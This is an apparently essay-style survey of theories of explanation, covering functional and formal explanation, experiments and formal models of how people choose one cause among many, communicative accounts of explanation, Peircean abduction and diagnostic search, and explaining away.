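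In response to the flagpole problem, Kitcher argues that people already explain the sizes of things by describing how those things came into being. This pattern also works for unlit objects. Deriving heights from shadows would add a second pattern but no new conclusions, so it doesn't belong in the best set of patterns.

This is ingenious, but it doesn't always give the right direction. Given the positions and velocities of the planets at one time, an astronomer can use Newton's laws to calculate their positions a year earlier as easily as a year later. The two patterns are equally economical, yet next year's positions don't explain this year's. Kitcher thought that causal order derives from explanatory order, but this case suggests that explanatory order derives from causal order.

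### Functions and purposes

*Teleological* explanations cite a function or purpose. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1976 that they are causal, even though they seem to explain something by what comes after it. On his analysis, a function explains why something is there if the thing has that effect and is there because it has that effect. For example, animals have eyes because eyes enabled their ancestors to see, so the seeing that explains their eyes happened earlier.

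*Functional explanation and the function of explanation* (Lombrozo and Carey, 2006) tested whether people follow Wright's analysis. In the first of five experiments, 36 Harvard undergraduates each read three short stories. One set of stories was about Sally, who owns a park with caves. Tourists like large caves because they echo. In the "design" version, Sally enlarges her caves to produce louder echoes. In another version, she notices that large caves are popular and enlarges hers without knowing why people like them. In the third, she enlarges them by accident while making them safer. Participants judged whether "because larger caves produce audible echoes" explained why the caves were large.

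| What happened in the story | Accepted the functional explanation |
|---|---|
| Someone designed the feature for its function | 86% |
| The function led to the feature, but nobody intended it | 50% |
| The feature came about by accident | 17% |

Responses depended on how the feature had come about, as Wright's analysis predicts, and did not differ significantly between stories about artefacts, animals' body parts and natural objects such as caves. But the analysis doesn't predict the 50 per cent figure, because the echoes had a causal role in that version too.

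In a second experiment, 32 students read only stories in which the function had an unintended effect. They agreed 81 per cent of the time that the change would probably not have happened without the function, but accepted the functional explanation only 53 per cent of the time. Misunderstanding the stories therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for rejecting functional explanations.

People also accept functional explanations when there is no designer. In the third experiment, 94 per cent accepted one for a feature that had evolved by natural selection, and 78 per cent for one that breeders had selected, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the fourth, 58 per cent accepted the explanation after a single story about an unintended effect, compared with 81 per cent of those who had first read two similar stories. Repeating stories about accidents had no such effect.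 Lombrozo and Carey conclude that people accept a functional explanation when the function both played a causal role and did so through a process that fits a general pattern. This gives some support to Kitcher's emphasis on patterns, at least as psychology, but people require a causal role as well.

People also accept some functional explanations that are scientifically wrong, such as the claim that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Deborah Kelemen and colleagues had people judge such statements either with no time limit or with about three seconds for each. Rottman (2017) reports that students, physical scientists and humanities professors all accepted markedly more of the false statements under time pressure, without a matching change in their answers to control statements. The scientists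 accepted fewer than the students, but according to The Psychologist they did no better than the humanities scholars. *Means to an end* reports a later experiment in which people under time pressure accepted an average of 5.86 out of 9 false purpose statements, compared with 4.52 for people who had to wait before answering.

These results need not mean that people accept purposes without thinking of causes. Lombrozo and Carey mention evidence that children tend to accept purpose explanations for things they think someone made. The maker's purpose would then be a cause, though an imaginary one. In *Teleological reasoning about nature*, ojalehto, Waxman and Medin question whether people are thinking of design and suggest that they may be thinking of relationships within nature. A quick "true" or "false" response can't distinguish these readings, since someone who presses "true" for the statement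 about trees may only mean that animals breathe the oxygen.

### Kinds

"It has stripes because it is a tiger" is a *formal* explanation, which explains a thing's feature by the kind of thing it is. The psychologists Sandeep Prasada and Elaine Dillingham (2006) asked adults to judge explanations like this. People found it natural to say that something has four legs because it is a dog, but not that something is red because it is a barn, even though they think barns are typically red. They also thought that dogs *should* have four legs and that a three-legged dog has something wrong with it, while they saw a green barn as merely unusual. Haward (2018) discusses evidence that young children's ideas of kinds share at least some of these features.

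A causal reading doesn't account for why people accept the tiger explanation but reject the barn explanation. On that reading, the tiger explanation means that whatever makes the animal a tiger also gives it stripes, which is roughly true biologically. But being a barn is also causally linked to being red, because farmers habitually paint barns red.

Woodward's test is hard to apply here too, because it is unclear what it would mean to make this same animal something other than a tiger. Formal explanations therefore seem to be a real but modest exception. The listener learns from them that stripes are normal for such an animal, but not how stripes form.

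### Reasons

The psychologist Bertram Malle, whose work Miller's survey draws on heavily, argued that people explain intentional actions differently from other events. If Ben trips, people cite causes such as a wet floor, but if he phones his mother, they usually cite his reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires on which he based his decision to call. They can also cite what led to those reasons, for instance that he is considerate.

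In one of Malle's studies, participants explained behaviours that differed in how intentional people judged them to be, and gave reasons mainly for the intentional ones. In later studies with Joshua Knobe and Sarah Nelson, people gave relatively more reasons when explaining their own actions than when explaining someone else's.

These studies show that people treat reasons as a special category, but they don't show that reasons aren't causes. Philosophers disagree about that, and Reutlinger and Saatsi cite Georg Henrik von Wright on the non-causal side and Donald Davidson on the causal side. Davidson's main argument is hard to answer. Suppose Ben calls his mother, and he wants both to cheer her up and to borrow money from her. Either desire would make sense of the call, but he may have called only because of the money. If so, the natural way to explain why that desire was his real reason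 is to say that it led him to call and the other didn't.

### Causal, counterfactual or several kinds

The strict claim that all explanation is causal is false if it covers mathematics, because some proofs explain why a theorem holds even though there is no causation in mathematics. Explanation by identity is also a problem for the claim. Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens were the same height because they were the same person, which is an explanation that doesn't involve one height causing the other.

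The weaker claim, that every explanation shows what the explanandum depends on, fits the bridges and the pendulum better. But it has trouble with Twain, because there is no clear answer to what his height would have been if he had not been Clemens. Lange prefers pluralism, the view that no single theory covers every kind of explanation. A review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes further kinds he recognises, including explanations that appeal to a statistical fact such as regression toward the mean. For example, regression toward the mean explains why students with the very best marks in one exam tend to do somewhat less well in the next.

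Pluralism seems the most plausible view of explanation in general, but Premise 1 is only about events, and for events it holds up well. Reasons and genuine functions are causes or point to causes. Even the number of strawberries was one cause of the mother's failure, so citing it gives causal information, whatever else makes the explanation a good one.

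## How people choose one cause among many

A machine that gave a complete explanation of a forest fire would mention the lightning, the dead tree it struck, the months of drought, the oxygen in the air and the laws of thermodynamics. A person would probably just say that lightning caused it. *Causal judgment in the wild* (Quillien and Barlev, 2022) uses this comparison to introduce *causal selection*, which means picking out one or a few of an event's many causes as "the" cause. The part of premise 2 that is easy to support is that people do this. The harder part is that contrast, normality and the listener's needs determine which causes people pick, and experiments support some parts of that claim better than others.

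### Why this rather than that

Bas van Fraassen held that a "why" question is unclear until we know which alternatives the asker has in mind. He called the fact being explained, together with those alternatives, the *contrast class*. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) repeats his example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The question is why Adam, rather than someone else, ate it if the stress is on "Adam", and why he ate the apple rather than something else if the stress is on "apple".

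Van Fraassen also let context determine how an answer must relate to the fact it explains. Critics objected that without limits on this relation, anything could explain anything. Harding and colleagues suggest requiring that the fact depend on whatever the answer cites, usually as an effect depends on its cause. The contrast then narrows down the causes but can't turn something irrelevant into an explanation.

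The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a rule for this narrowing, called the *difference condition*. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one has to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Carl may have ordered carrot cake partly because he was hungry, but he would have been just as hungry if he had ordered chocolate cake, so hunger doesn't explain why he ordered carrot rather than chocolate. His preference for carrot cake does explain it, because he has no matching preference for chocolate.

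Suppose Smith and Doe both had untreated syphilis, but only Smith developed paresis, a late form of the disease. Jones never had syphilis. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis, but not why he rather than Doe does, because Doe had untreated syphilis too. The syphilis was a cause of Smith's paresis whoever we compare him with.

A contrastive question can therefore be easier to answer than a plain one. Most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so the infection didn't make Smith's illness probable, but it is still a good answer to the question about Jones. The question about Doe may be much harder, and perhaps no doctor can answer it. Smith's illness also didn't rule out Jones's, which counts against the view that we answer a contrastive question by explaining why P happened and then pointing out that P ruled out Q.

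Smith's paresis and Jones's paresis aren't alternatives in van Fraassen's sense, because both men could have had it. The question about them compares two patients, while the question about Carl compares two things that one customer could have done. Lipton's condition covers both questions, but it relies on the idea of a counterpart. Smith's own infection could not have been part of Jones's life, so the condition has to require that Jones had no such infection of his own. This is clear enough for patients, but less clear for events with no obvious counterpart. Computer scientists have since formalized the condition using structural causal models.

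It is also uncertain whether every "why" question has a foil. Salmon discussed someone who draws a green ball from an urn in which few balls are green. He thought the contents of the urn explain the result, even though they made it improbable. But the same contents would also have explained a red ball, so they can't explain why the ball was green rather than red. If Salmon is right, some explanations aren't contrastive. This is compatible with premise 2, which requires only that a foil, when there is one, helps determine which cause to cite.

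### Abnormal causes, and when people prefer normal ones

The foil often leaves more than one candidate cause. If the question is why there was a forest fire rather than no fire, the match and the oxygen both made the difference. An event has many conditions without which it would not have happened, yet people still call one of them the cause. Germund Hesslow named this the problem of causal selection in 1988. Hesslow's answer was that we silently compare the case with others. The forest also had oxygen on all the days when it didn't burn, so the match sets today apart.

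Quillien and Lucas (2024), in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, separate the problem of choosing among causes from the question of whether something is a cause at all. The colour of the trees had no influence on the fire, which is enough to explain why people don't cite it. The oxygen did have an influence, so the causal facts alone don't explain why people leave it out.

Hesslow's comparison with other cases suggests that people will pick whatever was abnormal, and in many studies they do. When two cars collide at a junction, people blame the driver who ran the red light. They are also more likely to say that a gardener killed a plant by uprooting it than by failing to water it, and that a basketball team won because of a shot in the last second than because of earlier ones.

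But the preference for the abnormal cause depends on how the causes combine. Quillien and Barlev describe Bob, who finds history easy and mathematics hard, but passed both exams and graduated. If he had to pass both exams to graduate, people tend to say that he graduated because he passed mathematics. If passing one was enough, they tend to say that he graduated because he passed history.

In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) predicted this reversal from a formal model and then found it in two studies. They called it *abnormal deflation*, in contrast to the familiar *abnormal inflation*, where being unusual makes something seem more of a cause. In one of their stories, a computer has a bug that deletes some emails if anyone logs in. Two employees log in at the same moment, and only one has permission. People judged the employee who had permission to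 be more of a cause of the deletion.

This is hard to explain if people choose causes in order to blame someone. A wish to blame should make the employee without permission seem more of a cause, however the computer works. Quillien and Lucas report similar reversals for the other preferences. When either of two events would have been enough to produce the outcome, people favour omissions over actions and early events over late ones.

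Adam Morris and colleagues mapped the pattern in much finer detail in 2019. Their participants read about Joe, who draws one ball from each of two boxes and gets a green ball and a blue one. One group read that Joe wins a dollar only if he draws both colours, and another read that he wins if he draws at least one of them. The share of green balls in the first box and the share of blue balls in the second each varied from 10 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, giving 100 combinations. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that drawing the green ball caused Joe to win.

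- When Joe needed both balls, the green ball's rating rose as green balls became rarer and as blue balls became more common.
- When one ball was enough, the green ball's rating fell as green balls became rarer. It rose as blue balls became rarer, but only weakly, and mostly because of the cases in which Joe was certain to draw blue.

How much people think one thing caused an outcome depends partly on how likely the other cause was. It can also depend on whether someone else broke a rule. In a study of 1,008 people, Gill, Kominsky, Icard and Knobe found that when an outcome needs two people's actions, breaking a rule makes a person seem more of a cause, and this increase is larger if the other person breaks a rule too.

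Premise 2 is therefore too simple if it means that people cite whatever was abnormal. It would be more accurate to say that whether people favor a normal or an abnormal cause depends on whether the outcome needed all of the causes.

### Correlation across imagined alternatives

A single formula can produce the whole pattern. Quillien (2020), in *When do we think that X caused Y?*, starts from the idea that selection picks out causes that would also matter in other circumstances. A match would start a fire in many forests on many days, while oxygen is nearly always there and hardly ever followed by a fire. Scientists who want to know how strongly one thing affects another calculate an *effect size* from many cases. A single fire gives only one case, so the *counterfactual effect size model* supplies the rest from imagination:

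1. Imagine many ways the situation could have gone, each as often as it is probable.
2. For each of these, intervene on the candidate cause, giving it a new value drawn at random, and work out whether the effect changes.
3. Wherever the cause changed, divide the change in the effect by the change in the cause. For events that either happen or don't, the result is 1 if the effect follows the cause and 0 if it stays as it was, unless the cause works against the effect.
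4. Average these results, and multiply by the standard deviation of the cause divided by that of the effect. (The standard deviation measures how much something varies.)

If the effect doesn't influence the cause and nothing influences both, the final figure is the correlation between cause and effect across the imagined situations.

Suppose someone lights a match with probability 0.1, oxygen is present with probability 0.9, and the two are independent. A hundred imagined situations would then look like this:

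| Situations out of 100 | Match | Oxygen | Fire if it needs both | Fire if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 81 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 9 | no | no | no | no |

Take the realistic case, in which a fire needs both. There is a fire in 9 of the 10 situations with a match and in none of the 90 without one, so the match raises the rate of fires by 0.9. There is a fire in 9 of the 90 situations with oxygen and in none of the 10 without it, so oxygen raises the rate by only 0.1. An event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). That is 0.3 for both the match and the oxygen, and about 0.286 for the fire, which has a probability of 0.09. The correlations are:

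- match and fire: 0.9 × 0.3 / 0.286 ≈ 0.94
- oxygen and fire: 0.1 × 0.3 / 0.286 ≈ 0.10

The last column of the table covers any rare event and common event that can each produce the outcome alone. The fire example doesn't fit here, because oxygen can't start a fire by itself. When either event is enough, the outcome occurs in all 10 situations with the rare event and in 81 of the 90 without it, a difference in probability of 0.1. It occurs in all 90 situations with the common event and in 1 of the 10 without it, a difference of 0.9. The outcome now has a probability of 0.91, which gives the same standard deviation as before, so the correlations swap to 0.10 for the rare event and 0.94 for the common one.

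This calculation includes no rule about normality. A common event rarely makes a difference when the outcome also requires a rare one, but it often does when nothing else is likely to cause the outcome.

Quillien compared the model with the ratings of Joe's game. When Joe needed both balls, a version that divides credit between the two draws fitted the ratings better than all the rival models. When one ball was enough, it did no better than three others, including Icard, Kominsky and Knobe's. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first, the model wrongly gives Billy's throw a positive score, because it would have broken the bottle in some of the imagined situations. Users of the model therefore have to specify first which events were causes.

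### Staying close to what happened

Imagining alternatives purely by their probability seems wrong for another reason. People who wonder how a particular fire could have gone differently don't usually start from a random day in a random forest. Quillien and Lucas therefore added a part taken from earlier work on counterfactual reasoning by Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp. For each independent factor, the imagined situation copies what really happened with probability s, and otherwise draws a value according to its ordinary probability:

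chance of imagining x = s × (1 if x happened, 0 if not) + (1 − s) × P(x)

A value of 0.73 for s best fitted their experiments. For the fire, this means imagining a match in about 76 per cent of the alternatives (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.757) and oxygen in about 97 per cent. The correlations become 0.95 for the match and 0.28 for the oxygen. If either event alone is enough to cause the outcome, the correlations are 0.14 for the rare event and 0.49 for the common one. In both cases, the two causes rank in the same order as they would if people didn't stay close to what happened, so a simple example like the fire can't be used to test whether they do.

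Nor can it separate this model from the one that Icard, Kominsky and Knobe proposed. Their *necessity-sufficiency model* asks whether the outcome would have failed to happen without the cause in the actual situation (necessity), and how often adding the cause would bring about the outcome where both are missing (sufficiency). It combines the two as follows, where p is the chance of imagining the cause:

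strength = (1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

With a probability of 0.1 for the match and 0.9 for the oxygen, and no copying, this gives 0.99 for the match and 0.19 for the oxygen if the fire needs both. If either is enough, it gives 0.10 for the match and 0.90 for the oxygen.

Quillien and Lucas needed more complicated games to tell the models apart. In their first study, a player drew one ball from each of four urns and won with at least three coloured balls. In two urns, one ball in ten was coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten were. The player drew four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary for the win. In this case, the necessity-sufficiency model predicts more credit for the likely draws. The effect size model predicts more for the unlikely ones, because a player normally gets coloured balls from the two mostly coloured urns and still needs one from the others. The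 37 participants gave the unlikely draws an average of 6.45 out of 9 and the likely ones 5.35.

The next study used three urns of 20 balls each, containing 1, 10 and 19 coloured balls. A player needed two coloured balls to win. One group of 275 people saw a player draw three coloured balls, and another group of 267 saw a player draw a black ball from the urn with 19 coloured balls and coloured balls from the other two.

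| What the player drew | Hardest urn | Middle urn | Easiest urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three coloured balls | 5.67 | 6.57 | 5.20 |
| Two coloured balls, black from the easiest urn | 7.44 | 6.42 | not rated |

The odds and the rules were the same for both groups, but they ranked the hardest and middle urns in opposite orders. A model that samples alternatives by probability alone can't produce this reversal. It makes sense if people imagine alternatives close to what happened. The second group would then have mostly imagined rounds in which the easy urn failed. In those rounds the player needs both of the other urns, so the result usually depends on the hardest one.

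The effect size model didn't always fit best. In a third study, the necessity-sufficiency model correlated at 0.98 with the average ratings and the effect size model at 0.80, though the two fit individual answers about equally well. Neither correlation means much, because there were only five averages to fit. People's judgments seem to depend both on probabilities and on what actually happened, but the exact formula is less certain.

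### Elections, colliding balls and mice

Games with urns are easy to model because the experimenter sets the odds. Quillien and Barlev tested the effect size model on a real event with many causes, Joe Biden's victory in the 2020 US presidential election. About a month after the vote, 207 Americans who had followed the election considered 26 states. For each one, they rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that Biden won the presidency because he won that state.

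The researchers took their imagined alternatives from the simulations behind two election forecasts, 40,000 from FiveThirtyEight and 80,000 from *The Economist*. In each simulated election, they redrew one state's result at random, kept the other states fixed, and checked whether the winner changed. A state gets a high score if it has many electoral votes and could have gone either way. Georgia had 16 votes, and FiveThirtyEight gave Biden a 58 per cent chance of winning it. California has far more votes, but Biden lost it in hardly any simulations.

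The effect size model's scores correlated at 0.77 with people's average ratings, with either forecast's simulations. The necessity-sufficiency model's scores correlated at 0.62 and 0.57. That model could score only 12 or 21 of the states, depending on the forecast, but on the same states the effect size model still reached 0.74 and 0.75. A model that ignored probabilities and used how close each state came to being decisive in the actual result reached 0.36. The effect size model still fit people's ratings when the researchers controlled for how surprising each win was and how large each state was, so these factors don't fully explain the fit. People rated Wisconsin above California, which has more than five times as many votes. Biden and Trump voters ranked the states almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97, although most of the 29 Trump voters didn't think that Biden had won legitimately.

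These results are impressive for a model with no adjustable numbers, but they don't show that people imagined alternative elections. Journalists had spent months discussing the states that would decide the result, and participants may have repeated what they had heard. Quillien and Barlev accept that people could have drawn on news coverage and on information from after the vote. They present the model as a description of people's judgments and leave open how people arrive at them.

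The best evidence that people imagine alternatives comes from experiments with moving balls. Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues showed people short clips in which ball A hits ball B, and B then goes through a gate or misses it. One group judged whether A caused the outcome, and another judged whether B would have gone through the gate if A had not been there. The surer the second group was that the outcome would have been different without A, the more strongly the first group agreed that A caused it. In some pairs of clips, the balls moved identically, but an obstacle that B never touched changed where B would have gone without A, and people's causal judgments changed too. In an eye-tracking study, people judging causes looked along the path that B would have taken without the collision.

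Their *counterfactual simulation model* removes A from the scene, simulates B's movement many times with small random disturbances, and counts how often the outcome changes. It mainly captures uncertainty about whether A made a difference, whereas the effect size model compares causes that all made a difference. A fuller version also accounts for whether A affected *how* the outcome came about.

The clips with the obstacle are hard to reconcile with theories on which causation is a transfer of force, because the forces were the same in both. Quillien and Lucas got a similar result from 357 people, using a pinball-like game. A flipper at the top sent the ball to one of two lower flippers, which sent it into a winning bucket. The ball never reached the other lower flipper, but the direction it pointed affected how people rated the top flipper as a cause. The average rating was 7.11 out of 9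 when the unused flipper pointed away from a bucket and 4.95 when it pointed towards one.

In most of these experiments, though, each cause acts directly and the rules are exact. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, instead used a system of four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually produces B, and either B or C usually produces D. B and D also occasionally appear for other reasons. After learning the system, 47 students made 56 judgments each. Some were about what would have been true of a particular mouse if one of its hormones had been different. Others were about how far D's presence or absence was due to another hormone.

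The study compared four models of how people imagine alternatives. All four used Quillien's correlation step to select causes, so the study did not test whether correlation is the right thing to calculate. Lucas and Kemp's method, which mixes copying and redrawing, fitted about as well as a new one that starts from what happened and moves away from it in a limited number of random steps. One of these two fitted best for about 70 per cent of the students, and a model that ignores what happened to the particular mouse fitted best for another 21 per cent.

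On average ratings the two leading models did very well, with correlations of about 0.95 for both kinds of judgment. For individual students, the correlation fell to 0.73 on average for selecting causes and 0.64 for counterfactuals. There were also errors that none of the models avoided:

- In a mouse with all four hormones, students gave A, the most distant cause, more credit for D than the leading models did.
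- If a mouse had B but neither C nor D, the models made the lack of C more of a cause of the lack of D than students did.
- When students imagined a mouse without C, they seemed to assume that B would stay absent if it was absent in the real mouse. The models left a fair chance that B would be there, and so made D too likely.

The typical student's value of s was also only 0.26, well below the 0.73 from the urn games, and values varied a lot between students. The tendency to copy from the actual situation therefore seems to vary in strength with the person, and perhaps the task. In all of these experiments, people were also told which causes were present, but outside the laboratory they often have to work that out first.

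### Choosing a cause for someone else

The theories so far describe what goes on in one person's head, but explanations are usually answers to questions, and a good answer depends on who is asking. The philosopher N. R. Hanson described a death in a carriage accident. The physician attributes it to haemorrhage, the barrister to the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder to a faulty brake and the town planner to tall shrubs at the bend. These people cite different parts of the same causal story to listeners who want to do different things with it, so, as Harding and colleagues point out, they aren't disagreeing.

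The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that people choose which cause to cite by the ordinary rules of conversation, such as being informative and relevant and not telling people what they already know. On this view, the match is a good explanation of a fire because the listener can take the oxygen for granted. If speakers follow such rules, listeners should be able to infer things the speaker didn't say from the cause cited, and Lara Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg found that they can. People who knew how two causes combined could use the cited cause to infer which of the two was normal, and people who knew which was normal could infer whether the outcome had needed both.

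This shows that listeners know the pattern, but not that the pattern exists for their benefit. Listeners can also tell where someone is from by their accent, which doesn't mean that people have accents for that purpose.

Harding and colleagues turn the idea into a formal model with three steps:

1. A literal listener hears "because X" and rules out every possibility in which X was not a cause.
2. A speaker who can foresee this chooses the statement that will lead the listener to the best decisions, less the effort of saying and understanding it.
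3. A more thoughtful listener also takes into account why the speaker chose that statement over the others.

An explanation is good to the extent that this last listener does better with it than without it.

When the speaker doesn't know what the listener wants to do, Harding and colleagues assume a general-purpose *manipulation game*. Situations come up according to their probability, and the listener picks one variable to change and scores whenever the change alters the outcome. If a fire needs both a match and oxygen, changing the match alters the outcome whenever there is oxygen, which is 90 per cent of the time, and changing the oxygen alters it whenever there is a match, which is 10 per cent of the time. If either alone is enough for a fire, the two scores swap.

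These are the same 0.9 and 0.1 that appeared in the effect size calculation before the adjustment for standard deviations. So the reversal that Icard, Kominsky and Knobe found doesn't help decide between the two theories. Harding and colleagues don't see the theories as rivals. They suggest that someone who judges causes by imagining alternatives may be imagining a listener who plays this game.

The communication theory covers some cases that a measure of causal strength leaves out. Suppose Charlie is cross with Bob, who arrived late and forgot Charlie's birthday last week. Bob knows that his lateness is part of the reason and wonders whether the birthday is too. If Alice tells him "because you were late", she cites a cause he already knew about, but he still learns that the birthday didn't matter, because she would have mentioned it if it had. Hilton's rule against telling people what they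 know would need an exception here, while in Harding and colleagues' model the answer is useful for the same reason as any other.

### How to tell the two accounts apart

One existing result bears on the question. Scores in the manipulation game depend on the rules and the probabilities, not on what happened in the round that someone asks about. In the game with three urns, changing the middle draw alters the result about 90 per cent of the time, and changing either of the others alters it 50 per cent of the time. The middle urn should therefore score highest in both rounds, but people who saw the easiest urn fail gave more credit to the hardest one. The simple form of the game doesn't account for those ratings. Harding and colleagues note that one can instead sample the situations by Lucas and Kemp's method, which turns the score into Quillien and Lucas's measure. That would account for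 the ratings, but the theories would then no longer differ on this point.

A better test would keep the event the same and change the listener. Harding and colleagues describe a thatched house that burns down during a drought. The fire needed both the thatch and the drought. Bob knows about both but not whether either causes fires. If he is wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof, Alice should mention the thatch. If he is wondering whether to move somewhere wetter, she should mention the drought. Bob starts with four possibilities and each answer rules out exactly one, so the two answers are equally informative and differ only in how useful they are.

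An experimenter could give people this story, vary Bob's plans, and ask some of them what Alice should say and others how much the thatch caused the fire. Quillien's measure has no term for a listener, so on his theory the ratings of the thatch should stay the same whatever Bob plans, even if the advice to Alice changes. If the ratings shifted along with the advice, that would be good evidence that people judge causes with a listener in mind.

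The experiments with urns, elections and mice can't settle this, because participants weren't addressing their ratings to anyone in particular. Someone who favours the communication theory can always say that participants imagined a listener with no special plans, and that reply is hard to test until a study specifies who the listener is and what the listener wants to do.

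## Abduction, or reasoning from an effect to a possible cause

Someone looking at a burnt-out barn usually has to work out the possible causes before picking one as "the" cause. Premise 3 is that people generate these possibilities by abduction and then accept the hypothesis that explains best. Whether they should accept it is a separate problem from how they came to consider it.

### A reason to suspect

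Charles Sanders Peirce worked on abduction for more than fifty years, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reports a common complaint that his writings on it don't form a coherent picture. But he did give the inference a fixed form:

- Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
- If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
- So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

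Suppose the lights in an office are off at noon on a Tuesday. A power cut would make that a matter of course, and so would a public holiday or a staff outing. It is reasonable to suspect all three, since that only means each is worth checking. But if the schema justified *believing* A, it would justify believing all three, along with any other explanation that would leave the office dark.

Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. If A would make C certain, the likelihood is 1 and the rule reduces to

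P(A | C) = P(A) / P(C)

If C had a probability of 5 per cent, observing it makes A twenty times as probable. The increase is larger when C is more surprising, which is a good reason for Peirce to require a surprising fact in his first line. But if A's prior probability was 1 in 10,000, its probability is now only 1 in 500. The schema leaves out the prior probability, so it can't show whether A has become believable.

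Peirce also held that abduction is the only kind of reasoning that introduces new ideas. Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the schema doesn't introduce any, because A is already in the second line. Someone must have thought of the power cut before reasoning about it. Frankfurt considered reading the schema instead as a filter that selects which hypotheses to test. He rejected that too, because infinitely many hypotheses may account for a given fact, and the filter would let them all through.

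The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply to this second objection. A hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it. "The office is dark and Napoleon died in 1821" entails that the office is dark, but it doesn't make the darkness a matter of course in any useful sense. If the schema requires a satisfactory explanation, only a few hypotheses may meet this requirement. Frankfurt's first objection still stands, so the schema can't explain where hypotheses come from.

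For Peirce, we test a hypothesis after forming it by abduction. We use deduction to work out what else should be true if the hypothesis is true, and induction to judge the hypothesis by checking those predictions. In *Not so elementary*, Sooknanan and Seemungal describe medical diagnosis in the same way: the doctor uses abduction to think of possible diseases, deduction to decide which tests to order, and induction to compare each hypothesis with the facts.

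Modern authors mostly use "abduction" to mean judging which explanation is best, but the idea of a best explanation doesn't appear in Peirce's writings on abduction. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has flu, but orders a test because it might be meningitis, has made an abduction to meningitis in Peirce's sense but not in the modern one.

### Covering the findings

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whose view is close to Peirce's, treats abduction as a search strategy that should lead to a promising conjecture in a reasonable time. Computer scientists who wanted programs to diagnose diseases and faults had to specify that search in detail. In the simplest version, the program has a list of findings and a list of possible causes, each with the findings it would produce. A set of causes *covers* the findings if, for each finding, the set includes at least one cause that would produce it.

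Suppose the kitchen lights in a house are off, the fridge has stopped and the doorbell is silent. A power cut would produce all three findings, so it covers them by itself. A tripped kitchen circuit would produce the first two and a broken doorbell the third, so these two causes cover the findings together. A power cut plus a broken doorbell also covers them, but the broken doorbell is redundant, and programs normally discard sets of causes with redundant members.

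That leaves two candidates: a power cut, or a tripped kitchen circuit together with a broken doorbell. A program could choose the smaller explanation, which is the power cut, or the more probable one. Suppose, using invented figures, that on a given day the chance of a power cut is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a tripped kitchen circuit is 1 in 100, and the chance of a broken doorbell is 1 in 50. If the circuit and doorbell faults are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 5,000, so the power cut is also more probable. But if the chance of a broken doorbell is 1 in 5, the chance of both faults is 1 in 500, which makes the larger explanation more probable than the power cut.

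This is easy with three causes. With 20 there are about a million possible sets, and with 50 there are about 10¹⁵. Tom Bylander and colleagues worked out in 1991 when a program can avoid searching through them all. If each cause produces its findings whatever else is present, it is easy to find *some* cover without redundant members. The program starts with all the causes and goes through them one at a time, removing each one if the remaining causes still explain every finding. But if some causes can't occur together, or if one cause can hide a finding that another would produce, the problem becomes NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the running time growing explosively as the problem gets larger, and most computer scientists think none exists. Finding the most plausible cover is in general NP-hard even without these complications.

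*Propositional Abduction Is Almost Always Hard* reaches a similar result for problems stated in logic. If P ≠ NP, a fast general method exists only for very simple rules, which do little more than state that two things are both true or both false, or that exactly one of them is true.

These results are about the worst case, and a particular diagnosis may be easy, but they make it unlikely that people find causes by comparing every possible combination. *A novel model of clinical reasoning* describes a shortcut that physicians often use. The physician takes two or three of the patient's main findings, thinks of the diseases that could cause each, and starts with the diseases that are on every list. This is quick, but it only finds single diseases that could cause all the chosen findings, so if a patient has two diseases at once, the physician may start with a list that includes neither.

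### Explaining away

When several causes could have produced an effect, evidence for one of them can count against the others. Suppose that a barn burns down if it has faulty wiring or a dropped cigarette, and not otherwise, and that each occurs in one barn in ten, independently of the other. Out of 100 barns, one has both, nine have only the faulty wiring, nine have only the cigarette, and 81 have neither. Nineteen barns burn down, and ten of those had a cigarette.

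| What the investigator knows | Probability of a dropped cigarette |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 |
| The barn burned down | 10/19 ≈ 0.53 |
| It burned down and the wiring was faulty | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| It burned down and the wiring was sound | 1 |

The drop from 0.53 to 0.10 is called *explaining away*. The two causes are independent, so faulty wiring doesn't make smoking any less likely. But once the investigator knows about the wiring, the fire is no longer evidence of a cigarette, because the barn would have burned down anyway. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) explains that the probability returns to its starting value only if the known cause was certain to produce the effect. If faulty wiring burned down just half of the barns that had it, finding it would leave the probability of a cigarette at about 0.18.

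Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, show that this pattern can reverse when an outcome needs both causes, so that learning one occurred makes the other *more* probable. Suppose the barn burns 90 per cent of the time if both causes are present and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. Learning of the fire then raises the probability of a cigarette from 0.10 to about 0.23, and finding faulty wiring raises it further, to about 0.67. Whether an outcome needs one cause or both therefore affects inferences about what happened, as well as the choice of which cause to cite.

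People do explain away. In an experiment by Michael Morris and Richard Larrick, participants read an essay in favour of Fidel Castro. Its author had either chosen a side freely or been assigned one at random. Once participants learned that the side had been assigned at random, they became much less inclined to think the author liked Castro. Young children do something similar with a toy machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. If they learn that one of two objects is enough to activate it, they become less confident that the other one works too.

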